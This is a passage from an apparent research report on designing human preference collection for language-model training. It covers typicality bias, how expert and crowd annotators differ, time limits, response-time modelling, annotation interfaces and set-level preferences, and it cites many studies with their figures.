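Carelessness would also make ratings more spread out, but people in the first group did not write shorter explanations or spend less time per post. In a sample of the explanations, 51% of those from the first group drew on personal experience or knowledge of the issue, compared with 21% of those from the other group. Both groups were about equally likely to commit to a single reading of a post. Munir and colleagues conclude that people were confidently reaching different readings rather than becoming less sure.

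The study used posts selected as likely to divide readers, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary material. The intervention was also a model-led conversation rather than an extra line of guidelines, and the study did not measure typicality. Still, lower agreement after a revision does not by itself mean that the revision failed or that it worked.

### Piloting the question

Agreement is more informative when a pilot includes several kinds of pairs. A designer could write or select pairs of these four kinds, have other people confirm the quality of each joke, and set pass marks before collecting any answers.

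| Pair | What annotators should choose | Problem if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A good stock joke and an odd one that doesn't work | The stock joke | The question rewards oddness |
| A weak stock joke and a good odd one | The odd joke | The question rewards familiarity |
| A good joke and a good joke on a different topic from the prompt | The joke that fits the prompt | Annotators ignore the request |
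| A stock joke and an odd one, equally good | Each about half the time | Typicality still affects choices |

High agreement is desirable in the first three rows, where one answer is better. The goal in the last row is a near-even split. Repeating a few pairs can help separate differences in taste from inconsistent rating.

Finding unusual examples that are also good may be the hardest part. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce less predictable stories with Zephyr, several of the stories contradicted themselves. The researchers rated eight pairs without knowing how each story had been produced, and in six they judged the more predictable story both better and more creative. A pilot with similar material would make annotators look biased towards familiar text when they were only rejecting incoherent stories.

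## Choosing annotators: crowdworkers, experts and users

Two people can follow the same guidelines and still prefer different jokes, so a designer also has to decide whom to ask. Most collections use crowdworkers recruited through a platform such as Prolific. Some use experts, people trained in the subject or in writing. A company with a popular chatbot can also ask its users, who judge answers to their own prompts, usually without pay.

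Experts and crowdworkers want different things from a text, but nobody appears to have estimated the typicality weight α for both groups on the same responses. It is therefore unclear whether experts, who may have read more and tire of stock phrasing sooner, are less prone to typicality bias.

### Writers and general readers judge the same excerpts

The most detailed comparison is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from US graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and a description of what the passage should contain. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one AI excerpt. They also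 fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the books of each of 30 living authors, which produced 90 more pairs.

The 28 writers then served as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Prolific, who judged the same pairs. Three experts and about 20 general readers saw each pair without knowing who or what had written it. In one task, they had to choose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and had to choose the excerpt closer to its style. The two groups made 10,920 judgments in total.

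The table gives the published odds ratios. Values below 1 favour the human excerpt and values above 1 favour the AI one. The percentages, calculated from those ratios, are the chance that a reader picks the AI excerpt.

| Task and type of AI text | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
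| Style, fine-tuned models | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make annotators' preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human excerpt, which in a forced choice equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI excerpt. An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that experts chose the prompted models' text about one time in four, whereas ordinary odds of 0.13 would mean about one time in nine.

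The companion paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) explains some of the difference between the groups by analysing the reasons that the 28 experts and 131 lay readers gave for their choices. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said that an excerpt was "easier to follow". Experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax. Processing fluency is supposed to produce typicality bias through ease of reading, so the lay readers' reasons fit the hypothesis. However, lay readers could also have given these reasons because the AI excerpts really were clearer.

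Fine-tuning removed much of the AI text's stock phrasing, and experts went from rejecting the AI excerpts to slightly preferring them. The AI's share of general readers' votes also rose, from 57% to 70%, although it should have fallen if they had liked the prompted excerpts for their clichés. This suggests that general readers were responding to more than familiar phrases, but the comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuned pairs covered fewer authors and only one of the three models.

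Clichés don't explain most of the experts' dislike either. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and none of the human ones, and experts tended to avoid flagged text. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounts for 16% of that tendency. The gap between the two groups of readers is a more useful result than the win rates, because the models date from 2024 and their win rates are weak evidence about current ones.

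### Pay, care and agreement

Experts received $75 for ten quality comparisons, or $7.50 each. General readers earned about $15 an hour, so a five-minute comparison would cost $1.25. At those rates, having 1,800 pairs of long excerpts each judged once would cost about $13,500 with experts and $2,250 with general readers. Jokes would cost less to judge because they take less time to read.

Chakrabarty and colleagues required both groups to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two 450-word excerpts takes more than three minutes at an ordinary speed, so this check excludes only people who barely read them. Total time also doesn't show which parts a person read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimates how long annotators spend on each word of the prompt and the two responses, and suggests treating this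 reading behaviour as part of the preference data.

The researchers also excluded people who used AI to write their explanations. *Art or Artifice?* (2023), an earlier study of AI fiction, chose experts over crowdworkers partly because of an estimate that 33% to 46% of crowdworkers used language models for their tasks. Chatbots have become far more common since that estimate was made. A crowdworker who pastes two jokes into a chatbot and copies its answer adds the chatbot's preferences to the dataset, including any bias towards typical text from its training.

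Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did. On the κ scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, experts scored 0.41 for quality and 0.58 for style when judging the prompted models' pairs. General readers scored 0.08 for quality and 0.10 for style. With the fine-tuned models, the experts' agreement on quality rose to 0.67, which means two experts chose the same excerpt about 84% of the time.

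In some tasks, higher agreement is a good reason to pay for experts. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at replies that experts considered dismissive. In 48% of these conversations, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. These annotators were applying definitions that a person can misunderstand, whereas readers who disagree about a joke may both be right.

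Judgments from a group with low agreement can still be useful or harmful, because they can contain a clear overall preference. General readers agreed with each other barely more than chance, but overall they clearly preferred the prompted models' writing (95% confidence interval about 55% to 59%). A reward model can learn a small preference like this from thousands of inconsistent judgments.

### Why studies of AI fiction reach opposite results

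Some studies find that readers prefer AI stories to human ones, and others find the reverse. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, argue that readers value different features of a text. They combined five datasets containing 1,471 stories and 101 annotators. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would rate higher, using 17 features such as sentence length, ease of reading and changes of mood. They sorted the readers into two groups by which features the predictions relied on.

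The sorting produced one group of mostly lay readers and another of mostly critics and professional writers, even though it used no information about expertise. Sentence complexity, vocabulary and readability mattered most in the first group, while variety of themes, sentence rhythm and emotional range mattered more in the second. Creative-writing students were split between the two.

The groups also read different stories, which makes the result harder to interpret. These are the four datasets for which Marco and colleagues describe how often readers preferred the AI text:

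| Readers | Human writers | AI writers | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Writers of ordinary film synopses | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 creative-writing students | Authors of five stories | 12 chat models | 23% |
| 6 literary critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

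Readers lower in the table are more expert, but the human writers are also more accomplished. Business students might have preferred the *New Yorker* stories too. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing both groups the same pairs. The groups still differed, so differences between readers must explain at least part of the pattern.

One of the 17 features, the log-probability of the whole story under a small chat model, is related to typicality. It was about equally important for experts and lay readers. This doesn't establish that the two groups are equally biased, because the importance score doesn't indicate whether readers like or dislike predictable prose. The feature also depends heavily on story length because it is a total over all tokens.

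### The nearest test of whether experts resist typical text

In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024) come closer to testing the idea. They had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience rated 431 stories for creativity, and 96 people from Prolific rated 273 of them. On a five-point scale, the experts scored the human stories an average of 1.25 points higher than the AI stories, while the non-experts scored the AI stories an average of 1.19 points higher.

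The researchers then used a regression to find which features predicted the ratings. A positive coefficient means that a story with more of the feature got a higher rating.

| Feature | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in meaning from other stories on the same words | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Novelty (an automatic score) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.20 |
| Surprise from one sentence to the next | 0.09 | −0.08 (not significant) |
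| Number of different words | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.37 |

In the first row, more unusual stories received higher creativity ratings from experts and lower ones from non-experts. But the regression did not adjust for whether a person or a model wrote the story. The AI stories closely resembled one another, so a story's difference from the rest was also a strong clue to its author. The coefficients may therefore partly reflect a liking or dislike of AI writing in general.

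Raters also had to guess who had written each story. The experts were right 94% of the time, so they may have marked some stories down for seeming artificial. Non-experts were right 81% of the time and still rated the AI stories higher. The study had only two experts, which makes it hard to separate the effect of expertise from their personal tastes. It weakly supports the idea that experts dampen typicality bias.

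### Preferring human prose is not the same as a low α

Annotators can prefer human writing at any value of α, because α accounts for only part of a choice. Suppose that the prompted models' excerpts were 0.6 nats per token more typical than the human ones, though Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure typicality this way. The experts' 27% is −1.02 in log-odds, and the general readers' 57% is +0.30. The regression for measuring typicality bias splits each of these values into a term for typicality and a term for everything else, such as quality.

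| α in both groups | Typicality term | Everything else, experts | Everything else, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.02 | +0.30 |
| 0.57 (the HelpSteer estimate) | +0.34 | −1.36 | −0.04 |

Both rows fit the observed choices perfectly. In the second row, experts and general readers are equally biased, but experts see a large difference in quality that general readers hardly notice. Hiring experts would then raise b, the weight on quality, and leave α unchanged. This would help when one response is better than the other, but given two equally good jokes, experts would favour the stock one as often as anyone else.

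Peracchio and Tybout found that whether a product matched expectations made no difference to people who knew the product category well, which suggests a lower α among experts. But the lawyers in JudgmentBench were experts in their field, and length still strongly influenced their choices.

Experts' own taste can also narrow a model's output. The writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study all lived in the United States, came from a few prestigious programmes, and judged one another's work. Such programmes teach particular ideas of good writing, which change over time. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl, who describes a shift from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the following decades.

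When annotators share a preference, the gap in reward is larger, and training magnifies it. If a reward model matched the experts' 27% exactly and β were 0.1, training would multiply the ratio of human-style to AI-style text by about 27,000. Matching the general readers' 57% would instead multiply the ratio of AI-style to human-style text by about 20. The experts' data would therefore move the model much further, towards the style that these 28 people like. That may suit the developer of a fiction-writing tool, but in a general chatbot it could replace one narrow range of responses with another.

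### MultiPref could settle the question

MultiPref, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, already contains most of the data needed for a direct test. Two crowdworkers and two domain experts compared each pair of responses, and they could call a tie or rate their preference as slight or significant. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe about 10,000 pairs and 189 annotators from Prolific, who judged about 225 pairs each. They also released the individual judgments, which show how often annotators disagree.

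Unlike in the fiction studies, the collectors here defined expertise by education, such as whether a person had a bachelor's or graduate degree. A chemist is better able than most people to spot an error in an answer about chemistry, but a chemistry degree is little help in judging a joke about coffee.

No published study appears to have compared how strongly crowdworkers and experts prefer typical text. The regression for comparing two protocols would work here, with T set to 0 for crowdworkers and 1 for experts. The standard errors would also have to allow for each annotator judging many pairs. The analysis would be worth repeating on creative prompts alone, where domain knowledge should matter least.

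The regression needs a separate measure of quality even though crowdworkers and experts judged the same pairs. If the more typical responses in MultiPref are usually better, and experts care more about quality, then a regression without that measure will make experts look more biased toward typical responses.

The sample is large enough for a rough answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) used 9,413 MultiPref pairs in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. If about a quarter of them matched on correctness, as in HelpSteer, roughly 2,300 would remain. By the earlier estimates, that is enough to detect a difference between the groups if crowdworkers have an α of 0.57 and experts have no typicality bias, but too few if experts have half as much bias as crowdworkers. Two judgments per group for each pair would help a little. An analysis of creative prompts alone would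 have fewer pairs, so it could detect only a very large difference.

The data from Chakrabarty and colleagues are also public and would allow a similar test on fiction. But there are only 240 pairs, and each compares a person's writing with a model's, which makes the effect of typicality hard to separate from that of authorship.

### Users as annotators

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Users know better than any hired annotator what they wanted from their own prompt. Some may also be tired of stock phrasing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), five experienced users noticed typical AI vocabulary, formulaic sentences and cheerful closing summaries, even in articles that software had paraphrased. But their task was to detect AI text, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected it in a comparison.

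The main drawback is that users have little reason to answer carefully. A platform can't easily slip in test questions with known answers, because users write the prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other. Someone who reads carefully should prefer the stronger model more often than someone who clicks at random. They express this as

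P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, η is 0.12/0.24, or 0.5.

One user's choices give only a rough estimate. After 50 comparisons, the standard error of η in this example is about 0.29. Cai and Li therefore estimate how attentiveness varies across all users at the same time, with a standard method called expectation–maximisation:

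1. Start with a guess at the distribution of attentiveness.
2. Use that guess and each user's choices to calculate how likely each value of η is for that user.
3. Update the distribution to fit those results, and repeat until it stops changing.
4. Keep the judgments of the users who appear most attentive.

Users' choices alone aren't enough to estimate both μ and η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a μ of 0.6, or mostly inattentive with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately by having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs.

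The test used 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. Careful choices were generated with a reward model, and careless ones were random. Keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points in all four main experiments. Filtering made no difference when both responses came from the same model, as the formula implies.

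All the careful users in the simulation shared one reward model's preferences, so it could not show how the filter affects users with unusual tastes. Suppose μ is 0.74 and a user reads every response closely but likes odd jokes, which the weaker model writes more often. If this user picks the stronger model 55% of the time, the estimated η is only 0.21, and the filter will probably discard the judgments as careless. If the stronger model's responses are more typical, a user who always picks the more familiar response will look attentive. Filtering could then raise the dataset's α while making its labels look cleaner.

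A platform could reduce this risk by estimating attentiveness only from pairs where the stronger model's response is verifiably better, such as a correct answer paired with a wrong one. It could also use pairs where the two models' responses are similarly typical. Neither fix has a published test. Before deleting anything, the platform should estimate α separately for the users it plans to keep and those it plans to drop.

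## Setting the time limit and the interface

An annotator with ten seconds to choose between two coffee jokes may pick the one that is easier to read. If so, a tight time limit would strengthen typicality bias. A brief search found no experiment that varied the time limit when collecting preferences for language models and measured the bias. The closest evidence comes from psychology, mainly from studies of whether people believe a statement rather than whether they like it.

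### Time pressure and familiarity

The closest test is Sultan, Tump and colleagues' *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (2022). They showed 760 Americans 32 news headlines each, half of them false, and asked whether each headline was accurate. About half could take as long as they liked. The rest had six seconds per headline, slightly less than the 6.9 seconds people typically took in a pilot. After each judgment, participants said whether they had seen or heard of the headline before.

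The table shows how often a typical participant would call a typical headline accurate, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Unfamiliar headline | Familiar headline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 35% | 87% | 52 points |
| Six seconds | 37% | 84% | 47 points |

Familiarity had a large effect in both groups, but a slightly smaller one under time pressure. Time pressure also made people less accurate. They judged 69.6% of headlines correctly, compared with 72.7% for people without a limit. On the statistical model's scale, the influence of familiarity fell by about 11%, and the ability to tell true from false fell by about 18% for unfamiliar headlines. These estimates are too uncertain to show which fell more, so the result doesn't establish that time pressure reduces the influence of familiarity relative to that of accuracy.

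The time pressure was also mild, and participants reported familiarity only after judging the headline. Someone who had just called a headline accurate may have been more willing to call it familiar.

Research on the recognition heuristic suggests the opposite. This is a rule of thumb for comparing two things. For example, someone who recognises the name of only one of two cities assumes that it has the larger population. Hertwig and Pachur, in *On the psychology of the recognition heuristic*, argue that recognition comes to mind before other knowledge. They report that people follow the heuristic more often under time pressure, and that overriding it takes extra time. Sultan and colleagues note that a city's name is simpler than a headline, which may explain the different results. However, *Time to Decide?* reports an experiment where people were no faster when they recognised only one item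 than when they recognised all of them, which is hard to explain if people use recognition alone.

Typicality bias is supposed to work partly through ease of processing, which is different from familiarity. Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, tried to vary ease directly by having participants list either two or six reasons for or against a headline's truth. The first experiment had no time limit, and the second included a 20-second limit. Listing six reasons felt harder but had no reliable effect on how credible the headline seemed. Familiar headlines did seem more credible, with a correlation of about 0.40. This was a weak test of ease, because even participants who listed two reasons in the first experiment rated the task as difficult, with a median of 6.83 out of 9. Thinking of reasons may also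 feel different from reading a smooth sentence.

Time pressure doesn't strengthen every bias. Adding a third option to a choice can change which of the other two people prefer, and *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* cites several studies in which time pressure weakened this effect. In one, people had 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to look at three options, and the less time they had, the more evenly they split their choices among the three. For risky choices, *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* describes mixed results from earlier research, including a meta-analysis covering four decades.

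### Why haste could strengthen or weaken the bias

The drift-diffusion model, a common account of how people make quick choices, helps explain why the direction of the effect could vary. The version here adds a possible head start for one option to the model in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

In the model, a decision depends on a running total of evidence. Evidence for response A raises the total and evidence for response B lowers it, until the person picks A at +b or B at −b. In this section, b is the distance to a boundary, not the weight on quality. The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves. Random noise also moves the total, so people sometimes pick the response they like less. A careful person has distant boundaries and decides slowly but consistently. In this model, time pressure brings the boundaries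 closer.

Suppose that A and B are equally good but A is more typical. Typicality could affect the choice in two ways:

- As a head start. The total begins at s instead of zero, because A feels right immediately, and then wanders without drift. A wins with probability (b + s)/(2b).
- As evidence. The total begins at zero, but A's familiar phrasing keeps pushing it up with drift v. A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2vb)).

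The table compares a head start of 0.1 with a drift of 0.5.

| Distance to the boundary (b) | A wins, head start | A wins, evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 56% |

When the boundary is close, the same head start covers more of the distance to it, but the drift has less time to stand out from the noise. Haste therefore strengthens the bias in the head-start column and weakens it in the drift column. These figures come from the model, with arbitrary values of s and v, not from experiments.

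Even the second column is less encouraging than it looks, because a real difference in quality also acts as evidence. Moving the boundary from 1 to 0.25 cuts the effect of quality on the log-odds to a quarter. If typicality acts as evidence too, its effect shrinks by the same factor, so the annotators' choices get noisier but typicality matters just as much relative to quality as before. If typicality is a head start, its effect on the log-odds grows from 0.20 to 0.85 as the effect of quality shrinks, so its influence relative to quality rises about 17-fold.

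A tighter limit would reduce the relative influence of typicality only if typicality affected annotators' judgments later than quality did. This is possible, since a person may have to read some of a text before it feels easy to read. Sultan and colleagues suggest that time pressure may have disrupted the feeling of fluency in their experiment.

### Telling the two cases apart

A pilot could separate the head start from the evidence account with two kinds of data, both from pairs of equally good responses.

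First, the designer would randomly assign some annotators to answer quickly and others to take care. If the hurried annotators choose the typical response more often than the careful ones do, that supports a head start, whereas a share closer to 50% supports the evidence account.

The second is how long each choice takes. With a head start of 0.1 and a boundary at 1, choices of the typical response take 0.93 time units on average, and choices of the other response take 1.06. With the boundary at 0.25, the averages are 0.043 and 0.076. If typicality acts only as evidence, the two averages are equal. The comparison should use choices between the same two texts so that differences in reading time don't obscure the result. Sultan and colleagues recommend drift-diffusion models for much the same question about headlines, which is whether familiarity acts at once or builds up.

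In preference collection, though, deciding may take only a small part of the annotator's time. The drift-diffusion model treats reading as a separate delay before evidence starts to accumulate. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, and they must have spent much of that reading. A tight limit would mainly reduce how much annotators read. They might then judge a story by its polished stock opening, or miss the ending that makes an unusual story work. The model can't predict how reading less would affect typicality bias.

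### Response time as a sign of preference strength

Response times could also indicate how strong a preference is, which a plain comparison does not record. In the drift-diffusion model, stronger preferences lead to faster decisions.

Suppose an annotator compares a good joke with a weak one, with b at 1 and a drift of 1.5. The good joke wins 95% of the time, after 0.60 time units on average. If the drift doubles to 3, it wins 99.8% of the time, after 0.33 units. A developer would need many repeated choices to tell 95% from 99.8%, but the average time has almost halved. Li and colleagues use this relationship:

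v / b = average choice / average decision time

Each choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. The method was tested on answers simulated from drift-diffusion models, which were fitted to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times. Using times as well as choices consistently reduced errors in finding the participant's favourite option. The gain came mostly from strong preferences, and the times added little when two options were nearly equal.

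*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the idea to more complex reward models, including neural networks. The method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and the expected response times. It then fits the final reward model with a loss function that keeps small errors in those estimates from having much effect on the result. In the paper's experiments, this method beat training on choices alone. But all the response times were simulated, even in the test on an existing dataset of AI-generated images, where a scoring model determined both the choices and the times.

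Both methods make strong assumptions about annotators:

- The evidence starts at zero, so nobody has a head start towards either response.
- Time spent on things other than deciding, such as reading, is known or does little harm if the estimate is wrong. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text.
- Annotators pay attention throughout. Li and colleagues warn that this may fail in crowdsourcing.
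- In Sawarni and colleagues' analysis, everyone has the same reward function, apart from differences that the recorded features capture.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about response times. It uses them only to rank comparisons, and only within a group where speed should reflect strength of preference in the same way, such as one annotator's judgments. A slow reader's quickest answers then count as strong preferences even if a fast reader would have been quicker. With simulated response times, the method matched a reward model trained on choices alone while using 61% to 83% as much data.

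It did much worse with real response times from MultiPref, the dataset of crowdworkers' and experts' comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked each annotator's comparisons by speed, taking text length into account, and concluded that response time was not a useful signal there. They suspect that requiring annotators to answer extra questions and write justifications obscured the link between time and preference. Ranking comparisons by how much annotators agreed worked better, raising the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points.

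Typicality bias can distort both response times and agreement between annotators as measures of preference strength. If annotators are initially inclined towards typical responses, they will choose them faster, and a method that treats faster choices as stronger preferences will give those choices more weight. The trained reward model could then favour typical text more than one trained on the choices alone. Annotators who share a bias also agree more, so using agreement could have a similar effect. A designer should record response times, which take no extra effort to collect, but check how they vary with typicality before using them in training.

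### Breaking responses into claims

The layout of the screen can change how much a time limit matters. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017) compared two shortcuts for choosing between options. Take-the-Best relies on the most informative feature that distinguishes the options, and Tallying counts the features in favour of each. Take-the-Best uses less information, but it was slower and was impaired more by time pressure, because people had to find the right feature and ignore the rest. When a different format made that feature easier to find, the result reversed.

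*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to comparing chatbot responses. In its interface, GPT-4 splits each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface greys out claims less relevant to the question and draws links between similar claims in the two responses. Annotators can still read the full text.

Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 people from Prolific. Each person chose the more helpful response in ten pairs, five shown in DxHF and five in an ordinary side-by-side display. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, and a choice counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label.

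| | Ordinary display | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all participants | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | baseline | 18 seconds longer |

Among the 138 participants who expressed some uncertainty, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points. In a follow-up with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the greying. With so few people, those differences are only suggestive.

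DxHF may save time overall despite the 18 seconds it adds to each comparison. The advantage over guessing rose from 11.6 points to 16.3, and the number of judgments needed to identify the better response is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that advantage. One judgment with DxHF would therefore replace about two ordinary ones, which would save time if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds. This estimate is rough because the study used only ten different pairs and the gain in accuracy was uncertain.

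DxHF's effect on typicality bias is less clear. Separating claims from their original phrasing could reduce the influence of smooth prose, but Shi and colleagues did not measure typicality. Their accuracy measure can't reveal the bias either, because the HH-RLHF labels are themselves crowdworkers' choices. If those crowdworkers favoured typical responses, an interface that made new annotators do the same would look more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that DxHF moved answers towards the consensus, which they count as a benefit. Their concern is that the language model behind the interface might introduce a separate bias.

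They also consider the DxHF interface unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. The police-report joke, for example, is no longer funny when it is split into the claims "The coffee filed a police report" and "The coffee got mugged". DxHF makes most sense for long factual answers.

### Tracking what annotators read

An interface can also record how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose a topic, asked chatbots at least three questions about it, and either compared two responses or rated one at a time. Each conversation had to last at least 90 seconds. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. The final dataset covers 59 workers and 1,336 tasks.

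On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a response, especially a long one. They read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one. Some people read steadily to the end, others went back and forth, and some barely read the response at all, despite the 90-second minimum.

Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two responses each person had preferred, using 695 comparisons.

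| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% |

People tended to spend longer on the response they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse was most useful for long responses, which people had to scroll through.

The researchers also used these predictions to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Predictions from mouse movements without gaze raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Adding gaze reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam estimates were noisy. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11, but it used a different version of DPO, so this isn't a fair comparison between mouse movements and stated preferences.

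The study didn't measure typicality or test how changing the interface affects preferences, so it can't show whether careful reading weakens the bias. Its most practical use for a designer is to identify judgments in which the annotator never reached the end of one response, and the designer could then estimate α separately for them. If α is higher there, much of the bias may come from the opening lines, and requiring annotators to scroll to the end would be worth testing.

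Live chatbots raise another timing problem, because one model may respond faster than the other. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, suggests that users may see faster responses as more fluent or reliable. The platform shows both responses together once they are ready, but the paper cautions that differences in generation time may still affect attention. This possibility is untested. A designer can avoid the problem by generating all the responses before the session starts.

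### Testing a time limit

A pilot should separate the time spent reading from the time spent deciding, since a limit could affect either. One way to do this is to use short responses, such as jokes, and randomly assign annotators to three groups:

1. No limit. Annotators read both jokes for as long as they like, press a button when they have finished, and then choose without a limit.
2. A limit on deciding. Annotators read for as long as they like, but have three seconds to choose after pressing the button.
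3. A limit on reading. The jokes disappear after a fixed time, and annotators then choose without a limit.

Some annotators will make up their minds before pressing the button, so the limit on deciding will have little effect on them. As in any comparison of protocols, the pool also needs some pairs with a known difference in quality.

The order of the pairs should be random for each annotator, because people may judge differently late in a session. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a task in which people labelled hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and its results suggest that both order and fatigue affect the labels. The pilot could separately test whether tired annotators favour typical phrasing more, by comparing α in the first and second halves of each session.

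A generous time limit is safer if no pilot has been run. Rushing made people less accurate in the headline experiment, and in the drift-diffusion model it reduces the influence of typicality relative to quality only if typicality takes effect late in the decision. The limit can be long enough to affect only people who have stepped away from the screen.

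## Asking annotators to judge sets of responses

A reward model scores one response at a time, so a joke gets the same score whether it appears once or five times. If a developer adds up the scores of five jokes, five copies of the top-scoring joke get the highest possible total. Neither ratings nor pairwise comparisons can correct this, because in both, annotators judge how good each response is on its own. A set-level preference is a judgment about a group of responses as a whole, so annotators can mark a group down for repetition.

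### What a question about sets can capture

Suppose 60% of people want answer A to a prompt and 40% want answer B. Single-response judgments favour A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard preference training then greatly over-represents the majority. If the base model gives A and B equal probability, the reward model fits the 60–40 split exactly, and β is 0.1, the trained model answers A about 98% of the time.

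A user who sees two responses would be better served by one of each:

| Set | People who find something they want | More varied than two As? |
|---|---|---|
| Two As | 60% | – |
| One A and one B | 100% | Yes |
| One A and one response that nobody wants | 60% | Yes |

A designer could ask annotators which set is more useful, which is more varied, or whether each set contains something they want. The question about variety needs care, because the set in the bottom row is more varied than two As but no more useful.

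A forced choice between sets can also favor the majority's answer. If the people who want A prefer two versions of it to one of each answer, two As win by 60 to 40, just as A did alone. Asking annotators separately whether each set contains something they want avoids this, because everyone can say yes to the mixed set.

The mixed set is better only if the user sees all of it. A user shown one response at random from it has a 50% chance of getting the answer they want, compared with 60% from the set of two As. Set-level judgments therefore suit a shop-name generator that offers five options better than a chatbot that answers once.

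### Preferences between grids of images

Image generators often show several pictures per prompt, and researchers have collected preferences between whole sets of pictures. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, showed annotators two grids of eight images. They asked the annotators to imagine that they and their coworkers needed a picture for a presentation, and that two designers had sketched some options. Annotators then rated which designer's sketches they would rather present to the group, on a five-point scale with "the same" in the middle.

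The study covered three image generators and 1,500 prompts. Three people judged each pair of grids, which produced 13,500 judgments at an average of 106 seconds and $0.50 each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.57 for prompts from short captions and 0.58 for long descriptions, but only 0.33 for prompts that people had typed into an image generator, which are closest to real use.

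Variety alone did not predict people's choices. An automatic diversity score matched them only 42% to 53% of the time, depending on the prompts and the generators. Scores based on how closely the images resembled a known good example matched them up to 64% of the time. Arabzadeh and colleagues also tried reducing an image's score if it resembled images the viewer had already seen. In one comparison of two generators, this raised agreement with people's choices from 55% to 61% on short captions but lowered it from 64% to 59% on long descriptions.

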